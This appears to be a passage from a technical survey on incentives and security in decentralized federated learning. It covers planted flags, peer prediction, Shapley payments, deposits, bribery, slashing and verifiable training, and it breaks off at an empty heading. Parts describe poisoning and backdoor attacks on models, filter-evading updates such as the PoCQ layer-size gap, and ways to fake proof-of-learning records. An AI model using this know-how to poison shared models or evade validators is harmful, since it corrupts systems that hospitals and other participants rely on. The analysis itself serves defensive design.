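A system can keep validators attentive by always giving them something to find. In Zhao and colleagues' design, a trainer splits its work into stages and publishes a fingerprint of the model after each one. Fixed random seeds, which determine the order of the training examples, make every stage exactly repeatable. In a random minority of stages, called flags, the trainer uses one of two alternative seeds, which doesn't harm the model. The trainer commits to the list of flags beforehand but keeps it secret. Validators then rerun a random selection of stages and earn a reward for each flag they identify.

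The design needs two kinds of flag because, with only one, a validator that found the normal seed did not work could report a flag without first ruling out cheating. A validator that guesses between two kinds is wrong half the time, and the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the reward for a right one, so guessing loses on average.

If rerunning a stage costs 1 and a fifth of the stages are flags, the reward per flag must exceed 2/0.2 + 1 = 11. Checking a stage then costs 1.2 on average, because flags need a second run, and earns more than 2.2 even if no trainer cheats.

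A cheat can still pass off a fake stage as a flag. Validators who believe cheating is rare will try one alternative seed and, if it fails, assume the other, so they name the flag the cheat claimed about half the time. But the chance of getting ten fake stages past the check is only about one in a thousand. Without penalties, the number of stages to check grows with the logarithm of the length of the run, but a fixed number is enough if the penalty is comparable to the reward.

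Rerunning a stage requires the training data, so this method does not suit hospitals with private scans. A hospital group could instead test validators by mixing deliberately spoiled updates with the real ones. The group would have to trust whoever planted them much as it would trust a server, because that party could tell a favoured validator which updates were spoiled.

*opML* uses a different test, the attention challenge. The submitter of a result first publishes only a fingerprint of it. Each validator computes the result, combines it with its own address and fingerprints the combination. If this second fingerprint, read as a number, is below a threshold, the validator must respond. A validator that has not done the calculation cannot tell whether it has to respond, and it loses a deposit if it wrongly stays silent. Checking pays if the probability of having to respond, multiplied by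 the deposit, exceeds the cost of the calculation. In an example from 2024, *opML* assumes a calculation cost of $0.001, a probability of 0.1% and a deposit of $1. The expected loss from not checking then only equals the cost of the calculation, so the deposit would have to be slightly higher for checking to pay.

### Rewarding agreement invites copying

Without planted errors, a system has no right answers to compare votes with. It could pay validators whose votes match the majority, but a validator can match the majority without checking any updates. If 98% of updates are good and most validators are honest and accurate, a validator that approves everything will match the majority 98% of the time. One that checks every update but misjudges 5% of them will match only 95% of the time, and it has to pay for its checks. If every validator approves everything, they all match the majority and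 get paid.

On a public ledger, a validator can also wait for others to vote and copy them. Commit-and-reveal prevents this:

1. Each validator combines its vote with a long random number and its own address, and publishes a fingerprint of the result.
2. At the deadline, the ledger stops accepting fingerprints.
3. The validators reveal their votes and random numbers.
4. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints and discard votes that do not match.

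Without the random number, anyone could compute the fingerprint of each of the few possible votes and see which one matches. The address stops a copier from republishing somebody else's fingerprint and later its contents. In *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2024) apply the method to workers' reports and choose at random whose reports to compare. In Li and Dahmani's system, workers commit to their models before the client releases the test data, so they cannot train on that data or claim a rival's model as their own.

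Commit-and-reveal does not stop validators from sharing their votes privately before the deadline. It also does nothing about those who approve everything.

### Paying for agreement above chance

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward agreement only when it exceeds chance. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of hospitals that label medical images. A hospital earns more when its labels share more information with another hospital's. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) applies peer prediction to training shared models.

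In a simple version, two participants answer many yes-or-no questions. They each earn 1 if their answers to the same question match, and lose 1 if their answers to two different, randomly chosen questions match. Suppose yes and no are equally common and each participant is right 90% of the time. They agree on the same question with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and on different questions with probability 0.5, so each earns 0.32 on average. Two participants who always say yes earn nothing because their answers match in both cases, and participants who answer randomly also earn nothing on average.

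A participant who reverses every answer loses 0.32 on average when paired with an honest one, but two who both reverse their answers earn 0.32 each. If a fifth of the possible partners reverse their answers, an honest participant still earns 0.19. If more than half do, honest participants lose money, so the rule depends on an honest majority.

An older rule, Correlated Agreement, handles reversed answers worse. It estimates from the reports which answers tend to occur together and pays for those combinations. A participant that always reports the opposite of the truth is as predictable as an honest one, so it earns the same. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, return to simply rewarding answers that match. In one version, which needs no test data, each model parameter is a question, and the answer is whether the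 worker's update raises or lowers it. When they used it to adapt language models, free-riders earned about zero and workers who reversed their updates received large negative scores.

The designer no longer needs to know how the answers are distributed, but the rule assumes that every honest worker's answers are better than random and that workers make mistakes independently. A specialist hospital whose patients' data push many parameters in the opposite direction from most other workers' data will earn less, as it would under a similarity test. Witt and colleagues also model free-riding as sending a zero or random update, but a free-rider could instead resubmit the last change to the shared model. If successive changes tend to point the same way, this would match honest updates more often than chance and earn money without any training.

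Peer prediction also pays little when almost all the answers are the same. If 98% of updates are good, even perfect validators agree on two different updates 96% of the time, so they earn only 0.04 per comparison. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) therefore combines peer prediction with planted flags, which make the right answers more varied. It sets the payments so that a validator expects a profit only if it checks and reports honestly, provided the others do too. The designer must know how common the flags are, how often a check misreads each type of work, and an upper limit on the rate of cheating.

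### Dividing a reward among workers

Once validators have accepted a set of updates, the system has to divide the reward. Equal shares are simple, but a worker that contributes almost nothing gets as much as everyone else. Leave-one-out pricing pays each worker the difference between the value of the full model and its value without that worker's contribution.

Suppose hospitals A and B have nearly identical data, and either one alone produces a model worth 60, while both together do no better. Hospital C treats a rare disease and adds 12 to any model, so the full model is worth 72. Leave-one-out pays C 12 and gives A and B nothing, because each is redundant while the other is present. If both left, the model would be worth only 12.

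The Shapley value avoids this by considering every order in which the participants could join, and paying each one its average contribution:

φ_i = Σ [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum covers every group T that does not include participant i, n is the number of participants and v is the value of the model that a group can produce. Three hospitals can join in six orders:

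| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 12 |

The payments add up to 72, and a participant that never adds anything gets nothing. But an exact calculation needs the value of every possible group, which means 7 groups for three participants, 1,023 for ten and over a billion for 30. For each group, somebody has to combine the updates and test the resulting model, and may have to repeat this every round. Estimates based on a sample of the orders take less computation. Both methods need a test set that the participants trust and access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

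### Duplicated identities distort the shares

Hospital A can increase its Shapley payment by registering a second time with the same data. Each of the three identities is now equally likely to be the first to supply the value of 60, so each gets 20. A collects 40 instead of 30, and B's payment falls from 30 to 20. With ten identities, A would collect about 55. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) studied which payment rules can withstand an unknown number of such copies.

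A provider can also increase its payment without copying data, by splitting its own data between accounts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two providers whose data are useful only when combined, so each receives half of the value. If one splits its data between two accounts, and all three accounts are needed to produce the model, each account gets a third and the splitter collects two thirds. They use this example to prove that no rule can pay every registered identity its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable in all cases.

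Charging for identities limits the damage from splitting. If the model is worth 100, a second identity brings the splitter an extra 16.7, a third 8.3 and a fourth 5, so at a price of 7 per extra identity, the splitter would stop at three identities. Another payment rule, the Banzhaf value, gives no advantage to splitting in two in this example, but its payments do not generally add up to the value of the model.

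Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group similar data and calculate payments for the groups. In tests with artificial data, attackers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates collected 1.74 times what they would have been paid for honest submissions under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping cannot detect a provider that splits its data into parts with nothing in common, and may wrongly merge honest hospitals with similar patients. In federated learning, validators cannot see the data, so they would have to group the updates instead.

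### Contracts when costs are hidden

A publisher, the party that wants a model trained, may not know how much each participant can contribute or what that would cost. Under contract theory, the publisher can offer a menu of contracts designed so that each participant's choice reveals this information. Each participant must at least cover its costs, and must do best by choosing the contract meant for it.

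Suppose a unit of useful training costs a strong participant 1 and a weak one 2, and the publisher wants 10 units from the strong participant and 4 from the weak one. The weak participant's contract must pay at least 8. The strong one could take that contract too and make a profit of 4, so its own contract must pay 14 rather than 10. The weak participant has no reason to take the larger contract, because it would spend 20 to earn 14. The publisher doesn't have to know which participant is which, but it needs to know which types exist and their costs. It also needs their proportions to decide how much training to ask of each.

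*Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) combines contracts, deposits and reputation. Each contract specifies a contribution, a deposit and a reward, and a smart contract adjusts reputations and payments after every round. A committee, drawn with some preference for participants with high reputations, combines the updates. Wang and Zhao derive the best contract by considering a single participant that never breaks the rules, and conclude that it should contribute as much as it can. This simplification leaves out hidden types and cheating, the two problems the contracts are meant to solve.

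A simulation of the payments included 85 honest and 15 malicious participants and used randomly generated contribution scores instead of real training. The system caught most participants that contributed nothing but missed those that faked high contributions. The honest group earned 8.38 times as much as the malicious group, but only about 1.5 times as much per participant. If the same ratio applied to a worker with a reward of 10 and a training cost of 4, honesty would leave a profit of 6, while cheating would bring in about 6.8 before any lost deposit.

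### Where the money comes from

Of the 40 designs in the 2022 review, 28 modelled only the workers and left out any separate party that pays them, although someone must. If 100 workers earn 10 each and five validators each spend 0.5 checking each update, a round costs at least 1,250. The improvement in the model must be worth at least that much to the payer.

In DICE and in Li and Dahmani's system, a client who wants a particular model pays. In BFLC, participants pay for access to the shared model. Both sources of income last only as long as the model is useful enough to sell.

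Forfeited deposits are a poor source of income, because if every worker is honest, the only deposits forfeited are those taken by mistake when a test gives a false alarm. With a deposit of 90 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, 100 honest workers would forfeit 450 per round on average, nearly half of the 950 they earned in rewards. Wang and Zhao's model gives forfeited deposits to the publisher, who would then profit from false alarms and so should have no say in who gets rejected.

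Open networks such as Bittensor pay participants in newly issued tokens, but the money must still come from somebody willing to buy them. If rewards and deposits are both in tokens and the price halves, the reward of 10 becomes 5 and the deposit of 90 becomes 45, while the electricity and hardware for training still cost 4. Validators must then reject free-riders at least 8 percentage points more often than honest workers, up from 4, and honest workers leave once the false-alarm rate exceeds 2%, down from 6%.

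## Can economic incentives replace the assumption of an honest majority?

A deposit can make free-riding unprofitable, but a competitor may gain more from a ruined model than the deposit is worth. If most voters are honest, they can outvote that competitor however much it is willing to lose. Many systems that use deposits also need honest voters to decide who loses a deposit.

### The case for an honest majority

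The honest-majority assumption is useful because it doesn't depend on motives. A committee of nine that can tolerate two dishonest members can do so whether they are saboteurs or just have broken machines, so its designers don't have to estimate what an attack would be worth to anyone.

A system that relies on an honest majority has to define how that majority is counted. Counting participants works if somebody checks identities, as a group of hospitals can. Counting money makes false identities useless but lets a rich attacker buy votes. Credit for past contributions is harder to buy, but somebody has to hand out the first credits. Shayan and colleagues assume that Biscotti starts with a sound distribution of stake. They suggest basing it on an online data marketplace, a reputation score shared by competing agencies, or information from a social network, all of which rely on trust from outside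 the protocol.

DICE requires honest validators to hold more than two thirds of the stake, and Lin and colleagues include several measures to keep them above that threshold. Each validator's deposit must lie between a minimum and one and a half times that minimum. This limits the weight of any single account, although a rich attacker could get around it by opening several. Deposits and rewards stay locked until the validator has completed a further quota of tasks without a detected offence. Validators therefore have a reason to behave, since ruining a model may drive away the requester whose tasks they need to unlock their money. However, DICE's security proofs still assume the two-thirds honest majority.

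### The case for incentives

On an open network nobody can vouch for the participants, so a designer has little basis for assuming that most of them are honest. A system that pays for useful work doesn't depend on that assumption, because if the payments are right, participants who care only about money will train the model properly.

Paying for results also lets workers use better methods. A validator that checks whether a worker carried out a prescribed calculation would reject a better one. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* presents this freedom as an advantage of Gauntlet, which pays peers largely for how much their updates reduce the model's error. Peers can earn more by training on extra data or tuning their hardware.

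According to the paper, Gauntlet remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour its tests miss, and to a single harmful update that arrives before the sender's score has fallen. Gauntlet limits the damage by scaling all updates to the same size. The payments do nothing about the first harmful update, whereas taking the median of the updates limits its effect even if the sender has a perfect record.

### Gains from outside the system

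Suppose a worker that deviates receives an outside gain g, such as a payment from a competitor, and also saves the cost of training. As before, R is the reward, S the deposit, c the training cost, p the detection rate and q the false-alarm rate. Honest work then pays at least as well as deviating if

(p − q)(R + S) ≥ c + g

With R = 10, S = 90, c = 4 and q = 0.05, validators need to catch at least 9% of bad updates when g = 0 and at least 59% when g = 50. If g is above 91, even catching every bad update is not enough.

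This assumes that the attacker collects g whether or not validators reject its update. A competitor might instead pay the attacker only if the poisoned update gets into the model. The expected gain is then (1 − p)g, so a lower detection rate is enough to deter the attack.

| Outside gain g | p needed if the attacker always collects g | p needed if it collects g only on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
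| 50 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 91 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 200 | impossible | 0.70 |
| 900 | impossible | 0.91 |

A larger deposit helps only a little, because at a false-alarm rate of 5%, honest workers lose money once the deposit exceeds 110. Even with a deposit of 110, to deter attackers who collect 50 whether or not they are caught, validators must catch half of them. The most valuable attacks may also be the hardest to catch. A hidden backdoor could be worth more to a competitor than a visibly broken model, and it can pass an accuracy test.

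The outside gain is often in ordinary money, while the reward and deposit may be in the system's own token. If the token's price halves, R + S is worth 50 instead of 100, and no detection rate can deter an attacker who always collects 50 from outside. The attack might itself lower the price, which would hurt an attacker who holds the token, but *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) points out that honest holders would be hurt just as much. The paper also considers the evidence weak that such attacks depress cryptocurrency prices. If prices fall, the next attack becomes cheaper, and *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) warns that this could create a spiral of attacks and falling prices.

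*Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes validators who misbehave at a loss to themselves to reduce other validators' income and drive them out. If enough others leave, the attacker may earn more afterwards or win a majority more easily. Workers' margins in the example are thin enough for this to work against them. With a deposit of 90, an attacker on the committee who raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 7% turns an honest worker's profit of 1 into a loss of 1.

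### Buying votes

Bribery is a problem for both assumptions, because an honest majority can shrink if its members are willing to take bribes. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe that costs the attacker nothing if it succeeds. Suppose a validator earns 5 if its vote matches the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker who wants the committee to accept a poisoned update promises 6 to everyone who votes to accept it, payable only if the majority rejects it.

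| The validator's vote | Payoff if the majority rejects | Payoff if the majority accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 5 | 0 |
| Accept | 6 | 5 |

Voting to accept pays more in both cases. If all validators vote for the higher payoff, the update passes and the attacker owes them nothing. The attacker needs only enough funds to make the promise credible.

One remedy is to take deposits from validators who vote with the minority, and to take more when the vote is closer. If a validator could lose a deposit of 90 this way, the attacker would have to promise more than 95 instead of more than 5. But validators may also split closely over an honest update from a hospital with unusual patients, and some would lose their deposits for an honest opinion. Buterin notes that Bitcoin-style systems have survived despite a similar flaw, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic, but a designer who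 relies on that explanation is still assuming some honesty.

The briber and the voters don't have to trust each other, because a smart contract can hold the money. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built three such contracts aimed at Ethereum's validators. One buys votes for the briber's blocks. Another pays validators to leave, which raises the briber's share of the remaining stake. The third creates a market for influence over Ethereum's random numbers, so a federated learning system that used those numbers to choose its committees would also be vulnerable.

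Spreading power among many small voters can make bribery cheaper. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows this for cryptocurrency miners. A small miner's decision barely changes the outcome, and other people bear most of the damage. Suppose an attack would destroy 1,000 units of value shared equally by 100 validators, so that each would lose 10. A validator that believes its vote changes the attack's chance of success by 5 percentage points expects to lose only 0.5 by selling that vote, so without a penalty any bribe above 0.5 is enough.

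A count of malicious participants can therefore understate the danger. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) tested an attack in which validators leave out a victim's block, which the protocol's rules allow. In the Bullshark protocol, one attacker who bribed three honest validators had a success rate of 66.3%, compared with 58.2% for four attackers. Part of this gap arises because the attack also weakens the participants' own blocks, and the scoring did not count this damage for bribed validators. In the Mysticeti protocol, the same bribes made no difference.

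A vote on a public fact can also go wrong without a bribe. Polymarket, a betting site, settles disputed bets through a vote by holders of a token called UMA. In 2025 its users had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large holder swayed the vote, and the bet paid out as "yes" although there was no agreement. Later that year, according to *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes. Validators who judge updates have a harder task than these voters because they can't look up the right answer.

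### Who enforces the penalty?

Before anyone loses a deposit, someone must establish the offence and carry out the penalty. If validators do this by voting, attackers who control the vote can block their own punishment.

Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, show that this can happen even when the offence is obvious. On many blockchains, a validator that signs two conflicting blocks leaves evidence that anyone can check. But the penalty takes effect only once the validators have included it in a final block, so "the enforcer is the defendant". An attack could go like this:

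1. Validators register their willingness to attack in a smart contract. They have not yet signed any conflicting blocks, so there is nothing to penalise.
2. At a deadline, the contract adds up their voting weight.
3. If the total is too low, they carry on as normal and have lost nothing.
4. If it is high enough for them to finalise conflicting blocks and keep penalties off the ledger, they attack, block the penalties and withdraw their deposits.

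If the other rational validators join the coalition, each one does better by joining than by staying honest, for any positive gain and however large the deposits. Chung and Liu-Zhang adapt the scheme to work even in systems that reward informers or punish registration. But the coalition needs more power than it would need just to break the ledger's consistency, and the model ignores any fall in the token's price. They also accept that slashing is useful against careless errors.

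Slashing can punish smaller coalitions even when their attacks succeed, which an honest-majority assumption can't do. Budish and colleagues proved that a ledger can punish attackers without harming honest holders if the attackers have less than two thirds of the stake. Ordinary protocols of this kind guarantee consistency only while attackers have less than one third, so attackers with between one third and two thirds can succeed but will lose stake. This punishment requires honest validators to stay online and messages to arrive within a known time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, attackers with a third of the stake can sell it before anyone notices the attack.

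This result also depends on evidence of guilt that every participant can check. A poisoned update provides no such evidence, because its sender has not signed two contradictory statements and the dispute is about whether the update is bad. If a committee settles that dispute by vote, the system needs an honest majority on the committee.

Committee capture can greatly weaken incentives. Suppose an honest committee catches 70% of poisoned updates and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. With R + S = 100, the left side of the condition is 65, which is enough to deter an attacker with an outside gain of 50. Now suppose attackers capture the committee in 21.6% of rounds, as they would with Biscotti's three-member committees if they held 30% of the stake, and then accept every poisoned update and reject every honest one. The overall detection rate falls to about 55% and the false-alarm rate rises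 to about 26%. The left side drops to 29, well below the 54 needed, and honest workers lose almost 20 per round.

### Saboteurs among self-interested participants

A system need not assume that everyone is honest or that everyone responds to money. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a model with Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants. The altruistic ones follow the protocol even when they could gain by breaking it. The guarantees hold without any altruistic participants, provided that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine and the rest are rational. A group of 11 can therefore tolerate three saboteurs even if the other eight members care only about their own benefit.

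Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build a service whose members store backups of one another's files. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a response with the wrong contents, the two messages prove misconduct. A missing message is harder to judge, because an outsider can't tell whether the sender or the supposed recipient is lying. Members therefore stop serving a peer that owes them a message, and give extra work to peers that reply late. Where the protocol offers a choice of messages, the options require equal resources, so members save nothing by choosing the unhelpful one.

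The model treats colluding participants as Byzantine, so a bribe can turn a rational participant into a Byzantine one. In a group of 11 that already has three Byzantine participants, one successful bribe voids the guarantee. A trusted authority also controls who may join, and Aiyer and colleagues did not intend the service for open networks.

Federated learning poses a further difficulty because an update trained on private scans has no known correct answer to check it against, whereas a stored file can be checked against its fingerprint. The model therefore suits recording and combining updates better than judging them.

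### One honest trainer and a referee

If the training data are available to others, they can repeat the work. In refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to several trainers and gets the correct result as long as one of them is honest and the referee is reliable. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the idea to neural networks, with a referee that doesn't need a machine powerful enough to train the model. Suppose two trainers run the same 8,000 training steps and report different final models:

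1. Each trainer sends the referee fingerprints of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, which are saved states of the training run. The referee finds the first stretch of 400 steps that starts with matching fingerprints and ends with different ones.
2. The trainers rerun those 400 steps and save 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. They rerun these and narrow it to one.
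3. For that step, each trainer sends fingerprints of all the operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee checks that they match the trainer's earlier checkpoint fingerprint, then finds the first operation on which the trainers differ.
4. The trainers reveal their records of that operation. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks at the client's model. If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for proof that it came from the agreed checkpoint, or looks at the earlier operation that produced it. If they disagree only about the output, the referee performs that one operation itself.

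The trainers rerun only about 5% of the job. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about 1% of the computing resources used to run the model.

Requiring only one honest trainer is much safer than requiring an honest majority. If 30% of the candidates are colluding, the chance that eight randomly drawn trainers are all colluders is about 0.007%. A committee that decides by majority needs 74 members to keep its risk of capture at about 0.01%. However, each of the eight trainers has to do the whole job.

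Honest trainers must also get exactly the same result. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their totals differ slightly. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order. In their 2025 tests, it increased the time to train a one-billion-parameter model by 67% on an A100, a data-centre processor, and by 374% on a smaller T4. It worked only with 32-bit numbers and one processor per trainer. Arun and colleagues put the method's total overhead, including the duplicated training, at less than ten times the original computation.

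Verde's referee has access to the training data, which again rules out training on private scans. Hospitals could still use Verde to check the aggregator, because combining a fixed set of updates is a repeatable calculation. But the checkers would need permission to see the updates.

The referee must be trustworthy too. If the client acts as referee, the trainers have to trust the client. A smart contract could replace the client, but the outcome would then depend on the validators who run the ledger, which brings back the assumption that a majority of them are honest. Arun and colleagues left the smart contract, the payments and the prevention of collusion to future work.

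### Certifying the computation

Proof-of-learning, which Zhao and colleagues combined with planted flags, needs only one trainer. A verifier reruns a sample of the stretches of training between the trainer's checkpoints. If 1% of the stretches are fake and the verifier reruns 20, it has an 18% chance of catching at least one fake. The records may also be misleading. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists attacks that splice together records of different training runs or use made-up data. Another attack hides the final parameters in the data and submits a "training" program that copies them into the model, so the verifier gets a perfect match when it reruns the program.

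Zero-knowledge proofs give much stronger assurance that a calculation was done correctly, and anyone can check one in seconds or less. Producing them is still slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though the method changes only a small set of added parameters. Proving a job of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. Another system takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors. Proving has become faster since 2024, when it took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a much smaller image-recognition model.

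Proofs this expensive can undermine the incentives they are meant to protect. If training costs a worker 4 and proving costs 1,000 times as much, the worker's total cost rises to about 4,000, which a reward of 10 does not come close to covering.

Proving how well a finished model performs takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a model before an auditor chooses the test examples, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score without revealing its parameters. For the main operations covered, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. But the model's users have to trust the auditor's choice of examples, and a backdoor won't affect the score if none of the examples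 contains its trigger.

Secure hardware is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but its users must trust the chip's maker and the protected software.

Each of these methods checks only what happened after the data entered the computer, so none can show that private data were truthful or useful. Mislabelled scans can pass, as can scans invented by a free-rider that has no patients. Truthful data can also be useless, such as when they duplicate another hospital's. A proof can therefore bring the detection rate for skipped work close to 100% while leaving the rate for mislabelled data unchanged. Validators still have to test the update, or somebody has to audit the hospital's records.

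### Contracts and the choice of assumptions

Courts avoid the circularity of slashing because controlling the ledger does not give attackers control of the court. Known institutions can also agree to damages much larger than any deposit. Damages of 5,000 would deter a hospital with an outside gain of 50 from cheating if guilt made it only about 1.1 percentage points more likely to pay. But an innocent hospital with a profit of 6 per round would lose money on average if its risk of paying were above 0.12%, so the standard of proof matters.

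Somebody must also notice the damage and trace it to its source. Secure aggregation makes this harder by hiding individual updates. Even then, a judgment is of little use if the culprit is anonymous or has no assets.

Rangwala and colleagues recommend a central coordinator with a blockchain audit trail for groups that already trust one another and must keep thorough records. They see fully decentralised systems as better suited to competitors and communities with no coordinator they can all trust. The table compares the assumptions behind both kinds of system.

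| Approach | What it assumes | When it fails | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest majority by head | Dishonest members stay below one half or one third, depending on the protocol, and somebody checks identities | False identities, collusion or bribes push them over the limit | Approved groups of institutions |
| Honest majority by stake or past contribution | Honest participants hold enough of whatever gives votes, including at the start | An attacker buys or earns enough weight and then misuses it | Networks with widely spread stake and a sound starting distribution |
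| Deposits and penalties | Participants respond to money, and a reliable judge can detect deviation | The outside gain is too large, the token loses value, false alarms drive out honest workers, or attackers control the judge | Open networks where others can recheck the work |
| Mixed participants | At most (n − 2)/3 are Byzantine, and the rest are rational and do not collude | Bribes or cartels create too many colluders | Member groups with controlled entry and lasting benefits |
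| Refereed delegation | One trainer is honest, the referee is reliable and the work is exactly repeatable | All the trainers collude, or the referee can't see the data | Training on public data, and checking how an aggregator combined updates |
| Proof-of-learning | The verifier can rerun stretches of training, and its samples are likely to expose cheating | The trainer fakes the records or hides results in the code or data | Cheap checks of low-value work on shareable data |
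| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography is sound and the proof covers the right claim | The data are bad, or proving costs more than the work is worth | Short fine-tuning jobs and audits of finished models |
| Secure hardware | The chip, its maker and the protected program are trustworthy | Somebody breaks the protection, or the data are bad | Groups that can require approved machines |
| Contracts and legal liability | The parties are known, have assets and answer to a court | Nobody detects the damage or can prove who caused it | Hospitals, banks and other known institutions |

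## What have laboratory tests of these designs shown?

A design may assume an honest majority, a reliable filter or an effective penalty. To test what happens when some participants misbehave, researchers simulate the participants, program a few to attack, and compare the resulting model with one trained another way. These tests have repeatedly shown that filtering protects a model from crude attacks by a minority. There is much less evidence about attackers who study the rules, honest participants with unusual data, or people who respond to money.

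| Design | Model and task | Participants | Attack | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscotti (2018) | 7,850 parameters, handwritten digits; 25 parameters, credit card defaults | 100 or 200 | 30% mislabel examples | Undefended server |
| BFLC (2020) | AlexNet, an image classifier; handwritten characters | 900, with 10% to 50% active per round | A varying share add random noise | Undefended server; server using the median |
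| VBFL (2021) | Small image classifier; handwritten digits | 20 | 15% add random noise | Undefended server |
| DICE (2026) | Image and language models with up to about half a billion parameters; nine tasks | 50 or 100 workers, 678 or 1,173 validators | 20% of workers and 20% of validators cheat | An earlier blockchain design |
| PoCQ (2026) | 1.66 million parameters; images of colon tissue | 20 in its test of lying validators | Five kinds of poisoning, lying validators, free-riders | VBFL, a similar design called LBFL, and three averaging rules |
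| OpenCLAW-Nexus (2026) | ResNet-18, an image classifier; small colour photos | 1,000, of which 200 can train | 20% poison updates; separate test with fake identities | Several defences, including a central server running FLTrust |

The models tested are small. Even the largest, the Qwen2.5 language model in the DICE tests, has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Covenant-72B.

### Crude attacks by a minority

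The crudest attack adds random noise to an update. When three of the 20 devices in VBFL's test did this, an undefended server ended up recognising ten handwritten digits with about 12% accuracy, little better than guessing. VBFL reached 87%, roughly 10 percentage points below its accuracy without attackers. Chen and colleagues attributed this gap to the model never properly learning the attackers' training images, which made up 15% of the total. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because they had divided the images at random and the missing ones resembled the rest. Some noisy updates also fell within VBFL's 8-point limit and may have caused much of the loss in accuracy.

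Li and colleagues also used random noise against BFLC. In each round, 90 of the 900 devices were active, and the committee had 18 members. Attackers on the committee gave one another's updates scores of 90% to 100%. BFLC withstood a larger share of attackers than the undefended server or the one that took the median of each parameter. But noise is an easy test for an elected committee, because a noisy update performs badly, so honest members score it low and its sender doesn't win a seat. Li and colleagues didn't test attackers who train honestly until they win a seat.

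Mislabelled examples are harder to detect because the attacker does train on them. Shayan and colleagues had 30% of Biscotti's peers label every handwritten 1 as a 7. In the credit card task, the attackers labelled every default as a non-default. The undefended server had difficulty reaching a good model in both tasks, while Biscotti eventually did as well as an unattacked server. To withstand 30% attackers, however, Biscotti's verifiers had to collect updates from about 70% of the peers for its filter to compare, because a smaller sample could contain too many attackers by chance.

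In each round of the DICE tests, every malicious worker randomly either trained on mislabelled examples or copied an honest worker's old update. The final models achieved 96.1% to 99.1% of the score from an ideal run with no attackers or hardware limits, and the attackers earned nothing. Lin and colleagues also tested DICE with a fixed pass mark. Malicious workers collected 8.7% to 11.2% of the rewards in that test, because the shared model improved until even a poisoned version of it could pass. A validator that tests accuracy therefore has to raise its pass mark as the model improves.

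### Attackers who know the defence

In the OpenCLAW-Nexus tests, accuracy was 77.3% without attackers and 72.6% when 20% of the workers reversed the sign of their updates. The "a little is enough" attack, which keeps malicious updates within the normal range, reduced accuracy to 67.3%, about twice as large a drop. Krum's accuracy under the same attack was lower, at 58.4%.

Jia and colleagues also planted a backdoor, but they reported the model's accuracy on ordinary images, not how often the trigger worked, so the result does not show whether the defence stopped the backdoor.

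Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ against a wider range of poisoning attacks. Two of the attacks, random noise and reversed signs, don't depend on what other workers send. The other three use information about honest updates to stay within the range that a defence accepts. PoCQ's commitments make this harder because attackers have to rely on updates from the previous round.

These three attacks were not designed around PoCQ's rules, which have a gap. The size test rejects an update only if at least two of the model's four layers are abnormal. Suppose honest updates have a size of about 1 in every layer, and an attacker sends sizes of 1, 1, 1 and 100. Only one layer is abnormal, so the update passes. If the change to that layer is mostly unrelated to the direction of the honest updates, the update also passes the direction test. PoCQ then averages the accepted updates without limiting their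 size, so this one could ruin the model. Limiting the size of each layer would close this gap, but an attacker who knew the new rule would look for another.

### Validators who collude

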